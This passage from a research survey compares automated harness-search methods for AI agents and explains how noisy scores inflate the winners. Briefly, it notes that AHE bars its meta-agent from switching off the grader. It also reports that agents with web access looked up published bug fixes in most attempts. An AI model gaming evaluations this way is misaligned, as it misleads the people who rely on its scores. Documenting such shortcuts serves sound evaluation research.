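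The comparison covers one task, with no repeated searches reported, but a 15-point difference in the median over dozens of candidates is hard to attribute to luck. *Meta-RTL* (2026) provides similar evidence from chip design. A meta-agent wrote 16 harnesses, each with up to five trial runs but no access to the others. On new circuits, the best of these scored 0.105, while a harness from a search that built on earlier runs scored 0.266.

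Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries can't replace traces and may even hurt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Whoever writes a summary must decide in advance which details will matter, but an agent with a searchable database can look up whatever its current problem requires.

However, summaries can help when the meta-agent gets them in addition to the logs. In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses that plan trips and fill shopping carts. They gave the meta-agent a short record of each edit to the current design's ancestors and how it changed the score and the types of error. On the travel tasks, the share of edits that improved on the parent design rose from 31% to 41%. Without the record, the meta-agent would have had to work out what each edit had changed by comparing many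 runs.

In that study, letting the meta-agent browse did not by itself improve results. One version of the meta-agent could explore the current harness's code and logs with shell commands, while another received a fixed selection of them in its prompt. After equal numbers of test runs, the browsing version's final harness got 54% of trips and 58% of carts fully right, compared with 56% and 61% for the other version's harness. Neither version could browse the full history, so this is not a direct test of Meta-Harness, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the right evidence, however the meta-agent gets it.

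### What Meta-Harness found

In the text classification task, the executor, GPT-OSS-120B, sees labelled examples one at a time and then labels new ones. The three datasets involve predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions. The best harness found by Meta-Harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets. The best hand-designed competitor, a memory system called ACE, averaged 40.9% and used more than four times as much context. Putting all the examples in the prompt scored 40.8%.

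Accuracy rose by 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases, but fell by 2 on chemistry. The winning program makes a single model call. Its prompt lists all the possible labels, then the most relevant known example of each, then pairs of similar examples with different labels. A good engineer could have written this program, but the search found it among many plausible ways of arranging the same examples.

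For maths, the harness could look up solved problems in a collection of more than 500,000. Five models then used the winning harness to answer 200 new olympiad-level problems. Their average accuracy rose 4.7 points, from 34.1% without lookup to 38.8%. A standard keyword search gained 3.4 points, so the discovered refinements added the other 1.3. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was the executor during the search. Without it, the average gain is slightly higher, at about 5.1 points.

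The winning maths program uses different lookup routines for combinatorics, geometry and number theory problems. The meta-agent made it by merging the best parts of two separate lines of designs. A search that gives each candidate only one parent cannot directly represent such a merge.

The third experiment used TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. The search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. They also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6 as the executor, the harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-made harness it builds on. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, and the best competitor scored 35.5%. Each lead amounts to about two tasks, and the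 search had used the same tasks, so the results are weak evidence of a better harness.

In that search, the first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8% in the search's own tests, down from 64.4% for the starting harness. The meta-agent noticed that the prompt was the common factor. It concluded from the traces that instructions to clean up had led the executor to delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the fixes and got 63.3%. These percentages are consistent with 90 runs per candidate, which would make the remaining gap from the starting harness a single run.

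Three more changes to the harness's control logic or prompt also failed. In round 7 the meta-agent left the existing code alone and only added to it. The new harness runs one command before the first model call and tells the executor which files, programming languages and package managers the machine has. This saves the executor a few turns of looking around, and the harness became the best design of the run. A meta-agent that saw only total scores could hardly have reached the diagnosis about deleted files. Still, the actual meta-agent's first six attempts made the harness worse, even with all the evidence available.

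Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since obtained a clearer result, with separate tasks for search and testing. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, they ran Meta-Harness as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to exaggerate its gains. Claude Opus 4.8 was the meta-agent, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was the executor. Average success on three sets of software bugs rose from 57.8% to 63.5%. The search had used only Python projects, and the gain was smallest, at 2.3 points, on the set that covers other languages.

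### Agentic Harness Engineering

Meta-Harness gives one agent a large set of files and lets it decide how to proceed. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, gives the work much more structure. Its system, AHE, splits a harness into seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. *Middleware* is code that runs between the executor's steps, for example to require a final check before the executor can finish. Version control records every edit, so the search can undo one change without losing the others.

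AHE uses three agents, all running GPT-5.4. The executor attempts every task at least twice. For each task, the Agent Debugger reads all the attempts and writes a report on why they failed or succeeded. It then combines the reports into an overview. The Evolve Agent, which serves as the meta-agent, starts from this overview and edits the harness. It can open the reports or the original traces to check a claim. It can't change the scoring code or the model settings, which blocks shortcuts such as switching off the grader or raising the reasoning budget.

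For every edit, the Evolve Agent has to write down the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work.

The predictions also show that a coding agent with full access to the evidence can often explain why an edit should help but is poor at anticipating side effects. About a third of the tasks the agent expected to fix did get fixed, five times the rate of random guessing. It foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the random rate.

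Success on TerminalBench-2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. OpenAI's hand-made harness, Codex, scored 71.9% with the same model. As with Meta-Harness, the search and the final scoring used the same 89 tasks. Whether the gain holds at equal compute is a separate question.

Lin and colleagues then tested each evolved component separately in the starting harness. The new memory scored 75.3%, the tools 73.0% and the middleware 71.9%, while the new system prompt scored 67.4%, below the starting harness. A difference of two points is only two tasks, so the order of the lower scores is uncertain. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the harness's structure, not from written advice. This is only partly convincing, because the memory, which produced the largest single gain, consists of twelve written lessons. The separate gains of the three useful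 components total 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3, apparently because several components make the executor repeat the same final checks.

### HarnessFlow brings back the tree

*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) combines a coding agent with a fixed rule that decides which harness the agent must edit next. The agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, can still read the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate, much as in Meta-Harness.

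The rule considers only the five highest-scoring harnesses. If harness $i$ has score $q_i$, between 0 and 1, and has already produced $d_i$ children, its chance of being the next parent is

$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(q_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j/\tau)} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+d_i)^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j (1+d_j)^{-\alpha}}$$

The first term favours high scores, and the second favours harnesses that the search has rarely edited. Hong and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.35$ and $\alpha = 1$. They set $\tau$ to about one standard error of the scores, so that differences small enough to be noise have little influence.

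Suppose three harnesses score 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70 and have four, zero and one children, and $\tau$ is 0.02. Using scores alone, their chances of being selected would be 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Under the full rule, they are 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13, so the second harness, which has no children yet, is more likely to be selected. In AFlow, the part of the probability that ignores scores is the same for every workflow, no matter how often the search has already edited that workflow.

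Hong and colleagues call the method Monte Carlo tree search, but like AFlow it has no playouts, and a child's score never changes its parent's. The tree keeps count of edits and preserves old branches. On SWE-bench, for example, the best harness came from round 10 and descended from the harnesses of rounds 8, 4 and 2. Those from the rounds in between were either worse or led to other branches.

The coding agent can also use a library of 21 Python modules for tasks such as shortening old observations, keeping notes, running loops and checking tool inputs. It can copy and adapt them or write new code. The modules are only examples, unlike AFlow's operators, which define most of what an AFlow workflow can do.

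Each search had 15 attempts. The winner was chosen on the same tasks that guided the search, and the final scores came from a separate test set twice as large. GPT-5.4-mini was the executor throughout. Meta-Harness got the same starting harness, coding agent and number of attempts. The scores below are percentages, averaged over five test runs, and the last row is the average cost per test task.

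| | Starting harness | Claude Code | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAU2-bench (conversations with a simulated user) | 64.0 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 72.0 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.4 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
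| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.1 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.3 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 32.5 |
| Average | 58.6 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| Cost per task | $0.45 | $0.45 | $0.56 | $0.35 | $0.23 |

HarnessFlow scores highest on every benchmark, even when compared with two other production harnesses, OpenHands and Hermes, which averaged 62.6% and 64.3%. But both searches tuned a separate harness to each benchmark, while production harnesses have to work on any task. The result shows that tuning a harness to a particular kind of task improves performance on it, but not that HarnessFlow's programs would make better general-purpose products.

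BrowseComp-Plus is so expensive that it dominates the average cost per task. On a geometric mean, which limits its influence, Meta-Harness is slightly cheaper than HarnessFlow, at 9 cents per task versus 10. The searches cost extra. Testing the starting harness and 15 candidates five times each on about 100 tasks takes around 8,000 runs. If each run costs as much as one with the final harness, that comes to about $180 for WebShop and $7,600 for BrowseComp-Plus, not counting the coding agent.

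### Does a fixed search structure still help?

HarnessFlow's four-point lead over Meta-Harness is the most direct evidence that it does. The component library could explain part of the lead, but probably not most of it. When Hong and colleagues repeated three of the searches without the library, HarnessFlow still averaged 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for Meta-Harness on the same three benchmarks.

They also varied the rule. The next figures are averages over TAU2-bench, AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified.

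| Method | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness, no parent rule | 73.4 |
| HarnessFlow, parents chosen by score only | 73.9 |
| HarnessFlow, parents chosen by number of children only | 73.7 |
| HarnessFlow, default mixture | 79.3 |

Even with the library, a tree with only one half of the rule, whichever half it was, did about as well as no rule. So keeping a tree is not enough, and the whole benefit seems to depend on combining the two halves. That is possible, since a search with 15 attempts can easily use too many on one branch or too few on each. But the default run could also have been lucky. The paper's margins come from testing each finished harness five times, and a second search with the same settings could easily end several points higher or lower. Almost all of the difference comes from two benchmarks, and on AppWorld the three versions are within two points of each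 other.

HarnessFlow's lead over Meta-Harness also shrank with a stronger executor. When Hong and colleagues reran three of the searches with GPT-5.4, the lead was 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 on the same benchmarks with GPT-5.4-mini. Meta-Harness was marginally ahead on WebShop, where Codex beat them both. Scores started higher with GPT-5.4, which left less to gain from any search.

Fixed rules can decide what to edit as well as which parent to start from. *RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for what to edit, running every version of the search five times. The harness was a team of agents that brainstorm ideas for a recommendation system. In the structured version, a program first chose the type of edit and the agents to change, and rejected any edit that changed something else. Ready-made code added and removed agents. With 20 million tokens for each search, this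 structure raised quality on new tasks from 3.77 to 4.10 out of 5. Adding an archive of earlier versions as alternative starting points raised it only to 4.14. In this case, rules about the edit helped far more than rules about the parent, although the unstructured version was a simpler system than Meta-Harness and couldn't browse a full history.

Restricting edits can also hurt performance. In *BOXBOX* (2026), an agent that spends hours making programs faster can revise its own harness as it works. Over 14 tasks, the mean speedup after four hours was 1.58 when the agent could edit anything at any time, 1.35 when each revision had to stay within a set scope, and 1.51 when revisions were scheduled every 30 minutes. The fixed schedule also cost more, because the agent used model calls on reviews that led to no changes. The results may differ from RobustSGPO's because Zhao and colleagues' program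 varied the type of edit from round to round, which pushed the search towards changes it would otherwise rarely have tried, while the set scope in BOXBOX only ruled changes out.

AHE's agent failed to foresee most of the damage its edits did, which strengthens the case for fixed rules about which edits to keep, since these can check for damage without relying on the agent's foresight. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) accepts a new harness only if its total gain over its parent is positive and its losses on individual tasks add up to less than a set limit. It then tests the harness again before letting it influence the search. It also merges harnesses that solve different tasks, and keeps the result only if it solves every task its parents solved. On 41 new terminal tasks, the evolved harness scored 68.3%, a gain of 7.3 points, but this result is for the whole system and doesn't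 show how much the acceptance rule contributed.

Other researchers have removed almost all of the fixed structure. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), Claude Code decides which candidate to edit, which tasks to run, how often to repeat them and when to stop. *SimpleEvol* (2026) reports that a simple agent loop beat more structured methods at designing heuristics for problems such as vehicle routing. However, its searches had 820 evaluations, and the ranking of the methods became stable only after about 200. A harness search with 15 to 60 candidates ends well before that point, and with so few attempts, a rule that prevents wasted ones may help more.

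*AgentDiscover* (2026) stores all past attempts in a database, where a single query can apply the selection rule of a tree search. The coding agent can use the query's result, combine it with another or ignore it. This compromise between a fixed search rule and the agent's own choice may suit small budgets.

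## How reliable are the scores that pick the winner?

Nearly every search described so far ends by keeping the candidate with the highest score. Every score depends partly on luck, and good luck helps a candidate win, so the winner's score usually overstates how good it is. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

### The best of thirty equal candidates

Suppose a search writes 30 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each one on 100 independently drawn questions. The standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.5 \cdot 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. With $K$ candidates of true accuracy $p$ and $n$ questions each, the best score is on average about

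$$p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 candidates $\kappa_K$ is about 2.04, so the best score should be near 60%. The search seems to have gained 10 points, although no candidate is better than any other. With 400 questions the standard error halves and the false gain is about 5 points. The number of candidates matters less. With 100 questions, the false gain is about 5 points for 4 candidates, 9 for 16 and 12.5 for 100.

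Real candidates differ in quality, and noise also often makes the search pick the wrong one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) adapts a formula from animal breeding to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the measurement errors a standard deviation of $e$, only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Say 30 candidates have true accuracies that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each is tested on 100 questions, the winner scores about 62% but has a true accuracy of about 53%, while the best candidate's true accuracy is about 56%. With 400 questions each, the winner scores about 58% and has a true accuracy of about 55%.

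### Shared questions and repeated runs

In practice all the candidates answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together and the ranking stays the same, so only the error specific to each candidate produces the winner's curse. If half the error variance is common to all 30 candidates, the specific part has a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5, and the false gain drops from 10 points to 7. Half is realistic for candidates that closely resemble one another. Hu and Tang had models rewrite their own prompts, and 44 to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. The common part can still push the winner's score above or below its accuracy on new questions.

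Running each candidate several times on the same questions removes only some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because the benchmark contains these questions and not others. With $R$ runs on each of $n$ questions,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}}{R}\right)$$

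Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each question in one half of a benchmark and a 20% chance in the other half. Its expected accuracy is 50%, the data variance (from the choice of questions) is 0.09, and the prediction variance (from randomness in the agent's answers) is 0.16. The standard error is 5 percentage points for one run on 100 questions and 3.5 points for five runs, and more runs on the same questions cannot reduce it below 3 points. A single run on 400 different questions reduces it to 2.5 points, with fewer executions than five runs on 100.

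Repetition is more useful for comparing two systems on the same questions, because much of the data noise then cancels. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in such comparisons. He gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Two models with accuracies around 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Pairing their results problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The five runs per candidate in Meta Agent Search on ARC and in AFlow were therefore worthwhile. But repeated runs don't remove the advantage of a candidate that happens to suit the 20 ARC puzzles in the search set.

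Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove prediction noise from agents that work over many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. Small numerical differences in how the servers process requests change an early word or two, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then takes different steps.

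The standard deviation between runs was often around 1.5 points. With that much variation, the best of 30 identical harnesses would score about 3 points above their average after a single run on all 500 tasks. On 100 similar tasks, the gap would be nearly 7 points, which is as large as many of the gains reported for harness searches.

### When a search reuses its questions

The formulas describe a single choice, but a search makes many choices using the same questions. Hu and Tang measured the combined effect in loops where a small Qwen model improved its own prompt. In each of 20 generations, the model read its current prompt and four failures, wrote four new versions, and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current prompt. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. When the search used 16 questions, the final prompt's score was 13 to 20 points above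 its real accuracy, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

These loops started from one-sentence prompts, which left room for real improvement. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, the smaller model's real gain was 14 points with 16 search questions and 24 points with 256. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference. The distortion is worse when little is left to gain. The researchers restarted GEPA, a prompt optimiser, from the best program it had already found. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

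In these experiments, accepting a change only if its lead was statistically significant made the final prompts worse on TREC, by 7 and 12 points for the two models, because the test also rejected many good changes. Hu and Tang suggest that the simple rule may already be stricter than it looks, because a prompt that won by luck has an inflated score that later versions have to beat.

Correcting the reported gain is easier than improving the search. When the researchers scored the first and last prompts on 64 questions that the search had never used, the bias disappeared on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The experiments covered only prompts and tasks with short answers. Agents that take many steps add more randomness, so the winner's curse could well be larger for them.

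Researchers can also estimate how well the whole search-and-selection procedure would do on fresh questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates after the search and repeatedly splitting a new pool of questions in two. One part is used to set a weight for each candidate, and the other to measure their weighted average score. The idea is sound, but the default setting gives the top candidate only slightly more weight than the others. If two candidates score 60% and 50%, they get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result is close to the shortlist's plain average. Someone who plans to deploy only the top candidate would need a setting that gives it much more of the weight.

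### Can a search beat random sampling on a noisy benchmark?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports the most direct test for agent design. It compares Meta Agent Search (called ADAS in the paper) and ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system for evolving programs with language models, with a baseline that doesn't learn. The baseline gives a model the same prompt repeatedly, collects independent designs, and keeps the one with the highest score.

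The tasks came from AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Each method chose its winner using the 2024 problems, and the 2025 problems served as the test. The executor was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, and a design could call it at most ten times per problem. Each design attempted every problem three times, for a total of 90 answers. Random sampling scored 50 designs and ShinkaEvolve about 60. Meta Agent Search scored up to 90 because it can score a design again after repairing it.

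All three winners scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 problems, while hand-written majority votes over five and ten answers dropped only about 5. The 2025 problems were probably harder, and GPT-4.1-nano may have been trained on the 2024 problems, but both would affect the votes too. At least 5 points of the winners' drop therefore have another cause. On the 2025 problems, the majority votes scored higher than every design the searches had chosen.

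Selection noise is large enough to explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a vote over five answers would need more than 60 attempts per problem to reduce the standard deviation of its score to half a point. By that estimate, the standard deviation with three attempts is about 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good designs would score about 5 points too high. When the researchers ran the winning designs ten times on the same 2024 problems, the designs scored lower than they had when they were selected.

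The repeated runs also removed any visible difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling. The probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's design would beat a run of the randomly sampled one, counting ties as half, was 0.49. El and colleagues similarly found that independent attempts did at least as well as a growing archive. The comparison with random sampling is hard to dismiss as hostile to ShinkaEvolve, because Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, Risi works there, and a developer of ShinkaEvolve helped with the runs.

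The comparison with Meta Agent Search is weaker, because Meta Agent Search used GPT-4o to write designs while random sampling used the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also tried Meta Agent Search with Gemini, but it did worse, often writing designs that failed because they tried to draw plots. The experiment used only one small executor and one kind of problem, and none of the methods let a coding agent read full records of earlier runs. The experiment does show that a noisy score can cancel any gain from a search algorithm, which is a problem for any search that scores its candidates this way.

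### Scoring in stages

Running every candidate many more times would take a lot of compute, and most candidates are too weak to justify it. Gideoni and colleagues therefore recommend an *evaluation cascade*, in which every candidate gets a first score from a few runs and only the best fifth or so get many more. For example, giving each of 50 designs three passes over the problems and the top ten another ten passes takes 250 passes, half as many as giving all 50 designs ten passes.

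The winner is the finalist with the highest *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a design would beat one run of every other finalist. This may not be the design with the highest average score. Suppose one design always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but usually loses. The probability of dominance makes more sense for someone who will run a design once, but the average seems the better guide for someone who will run it thousands of times, since the rare excellent runs count too.

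With both changes, random sampling picked a design that did better on the 2025 problems than any chosen without the changes. So the sampled designs had included a good one that selection by three-attempt scores had missed. But that design only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting final results on the equivalent of at least 300 questions, and they accept ten runs on 30 problems as meeting that standard. In Wang's terms, the ten runs reduce the prediction noise but not the data noise. An agent that always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the other 15 scores 50% on every run, but the standard error of that score as a forecast for similar problems is about 9 points. With 300 different problems, the standard error would be below 3 points.

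Simple baselines can do well even when the scores have no noise. Gideoni and colleagues also ran searches for better bounds in nine mathematical problems, where a program can check each answer exactly. With $20 per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and a variant that showed the model a few random earlier programs did so on six. On one problem, an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, all the methods had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers let the programs search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. The search space made far more difference than the algorithm, much as Elsken and colleagues had reported for neural networks.

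### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

Better scoring costs more, and running candidates is already the largest expense in many searches. Several groups have tried to replace most of these runs with predictions, as AgentSquare did for its recombined agents. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AFlow with a method called SCALE. After a few normal rounds, the meta-agent reads each new workflow and predicts its score on the full validation set, which also guides the search. The executor then runs the workflow on only 1 to 3% of that set. SCALE keeps the prediction if it roughly matches the measured score. Otherwise, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the measured score, and moves it further when the gap is larger.

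On six benchmarks, SCALE used 54 to 83% fewer tokens than AFlow. Its final workflows scored 0.61 points lower on average, ranging from 1.3 points lower on DROP to 0.6 points higher on MBPP. The next figures compare each approximate score with the full score, over all the workflows from an AFlow run. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall exactly in line, and the error is the average absolute difference between them.

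| Cheap score | Correlation with full score | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | 0.05 | 5 |
| A few runs alone | 0.68 | 22 |
| Combined, as in SCALE | 0.52 | 16 |

The meta-agent's predictions were close to the right level but barely helped to rank the workflows. Nearly all the information about the ranking came from running the workflows on 1 to 3% of the questions, which with AFlow's data splits is about one question on HumanEval and at most four on MATH. One likely reason so few questions can help is that a single one often exposes a workflow that doesn't work at all, like the one that scored zero in AFlow's published MATH run. Searches that relied on the predictions alone did badly on HumanEval, where the final workflow scored 9%.

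SCALE also loses little performance because the best candidates are so similar. Wang and colleagues tested the five workflows that AFlow had ranked highest on four benchmarks. The top workflow beat the average of the five by 3 points on MATH and by about a point or less on the other three benchmarks. If the leading candidates are nearly equal, full evaluation adds little because choosing the wrong one lowers the score only slightly.

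Other groups train a separate model to make the predictions. *GLOW* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines a network that reads the workflow's graph with a small language model that reads its prompts. The system predicts whether the workflow will solve a given question. When it replaced real runs in AFlow on three benchmarks, the search took 98.7% less time and the final workflows scored 3.1 points lower on average. Random scores saved about as much time, but the final workflows scored 22 points lower, so the search needs some real information about quality. With two earlier predictors, the final workflows scored 7 and 5 points lower.

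A loss of 3 points is not small in this field, since AFlow's lead over self-consistency was 4.3 points in its original tests. The time saved also doesn't count the work of collecting training data, which involved running nearly 1,500 workflows. GLOW's prediction accuracy, 64 to 87% depending on the domain, may be somewhat inflated. The largest part of the data pairs each of 189 workflows with each of 2,400 questions. If the researchers split these pairs at random, as their description suggests, nearly every workflow in the test set also appeared in the training set with other questions.

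Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSwift*, use predictions more cautiously. They trained their *value model*, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a collection of 220 scored agents, holding out a tenth for testing. On the held-out agents, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.90 with the real one, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4o with examples and 0.06 for GPT-4o without any. These figures come from only 22 agents. The model adapted to a new benchmark with 30 scored examples.

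In each round of AgentSwift, the search swaps a part of the current agent, writes a new part, and then repairs weaknesses that showed up in failed runs. Each step produces several versions, and the value model picks one for the next step. The executor then runs the final version on real tasks, and the search records its measured score. A bad prediction can therefore waste a round or discard a good design, but it can't by itself make a poor agent look like a success. Measuring the final version matters because predictors are also subject to the winner's curse. A search that keeps the designs a predictor scores highest will tend to select those it overrates, and running the predictor again only repeats the error.

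With each method limited to testing 60 agents, AgentSwift beat AgentSquare on all seven benchmarks, for example by 80.6% to 70.1% on ALFWorld. AgentSwift's value model accounts for only part of that lead, because AgentSwift also had a larger search space and the limit of 60 doesn't seem to include the 220 agents used to train the model.

### A new workflow for every question?

Some methods avoid choosing a single winner. ScoreFlow, for example, trains a model to write a separate workflow for each question, so that it can treat easy and hard questions differently. Wang and colleagues asked whether separate workflows are necessary. The table shows percentages of test questions, and "covered" means that at least one of five attempts was right.

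| | AFlow's best workflow, one answer | Covered by AFlow's best five | Covered by five runs of the best | ScoreFlow, one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 90.3 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

If a question counts as solved when any of five fixed workflows answers it correctly, the five together solve more questions than ScoreFlow on three of the four benchmarks and nearly as many on GSM8K. Even five runs of one workflow beat ScoreFlow or come within about a point of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small set of reusable workflows can provide most of the benefit of writing a new one each time.

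However, the comparison favours the fixed workflows, because coverage allows them five attempts per question and ScoreFlow gets only one. With one answer each, ScoreFlow beats AFlow's best workflow by 1.2 to 1.4 points on three benchmarks and loses by 0.3 points on HumanEval. Writing a separate workflow for each question may therefore help a little on these benchmarks, but most questions don't need one.

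## Do designed agents beat simple methods given the same compute?

An agent found by search usually calls its model several times per question, which helps even without a clever design. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time, and a search finds an agent that makes ten calls per question and scores 70%. A majority vote over ten independent answers from the same model, with ties settled by a coin toss, would score about 73%, so the ten-point gain doesn't show that the design helped. A fair test compares the agent with a simple method that makes the same number of calls, and simple votes have already beaten designed agents in such a comparison on AIME.

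### What goes into a fair budget

Calls are easy to count, but they differ in length and price. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) instead gave every method the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Even this limit was hard to enforce. In a single call, Gemini 2.5 models wrote much less visible reasoning than the limit allowed, while several agents sharing the same limit wrote more in total.

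The price of running a design also depends on caching, because providers charge less for text that the model has just processed. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares running AFlow's workflows as separate agents with running them as one continuous conversation with a single agent. The single conversation was at least as accurate, and it was much cheaper, mostly because the model could reuse its earlier computation.

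The search runs only once, so the compute it adds per question depends on how many questions the agent goes on to answer, as in the break-even calculation. This added compute is large for a benchmark with 200 questions but close to zero for a busy product.

Access to correct answers can matter more than either cost. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Its success rate reaches 97% if a test identifies the attempt that worked, but may stay close to 50% if the agent has to guess. So if a search uses test results, the baseline should use them too.

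Agents with web access can also look up the answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on real software bugs with web access, and the agent looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han threw these results away and cut off the network.

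### Six automatic systems against a five-way vote

The broadest comparison so far is *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, from June 2026. It tests six systems that design teams of agents automatically against self-consistency with five samples. Two of the six are Meta Agent Search and AFlow. The others work as follows:

- *DyLAN* gives each question to four agents with different roles and keeps the most useful ones over up to three rounds.
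- *MAS-Zero* redesigns the workflow for every question. It tries four standard designs and then five rounds of new ones, and a verifier picks one of the answers.
- *MaAS* trains a controller that chooses a sequence of operators for each question.
- *MAS-Orchestra* uses a model trained by reinforcement learning to hand each question to ready-made agents, such as a debate.

The next table shows percentage accuracy with GPT-5 and the total cost over all four benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and HLE-Maths is the maths section of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. SWE-Bench Lite consists of software bugs to fix, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions.

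| | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus | Average | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought, one call | 87.1 | 29.9 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 61.1 | $68 |
| Self-consistency, 5 samples | 87.4 | 33.9 | 57.1 | 83.9 | 65.6 | $516 |
| DyLAN | 82.3 | 35.5 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 62.5 | $426 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 77.9 | 60.7 | $360 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 60.5 | $4,294 |
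| MaAS | 87.0 | 35.3 | 32.7 | 81.6 | 59.1 | $481 |
| AFlow | 84.1 | 32.7 | 39.1 | 75.8 | 57.9 | $2,247 |
| Meta Agent Search | 85.2 | 34.6 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 53.7 | $2,454 |

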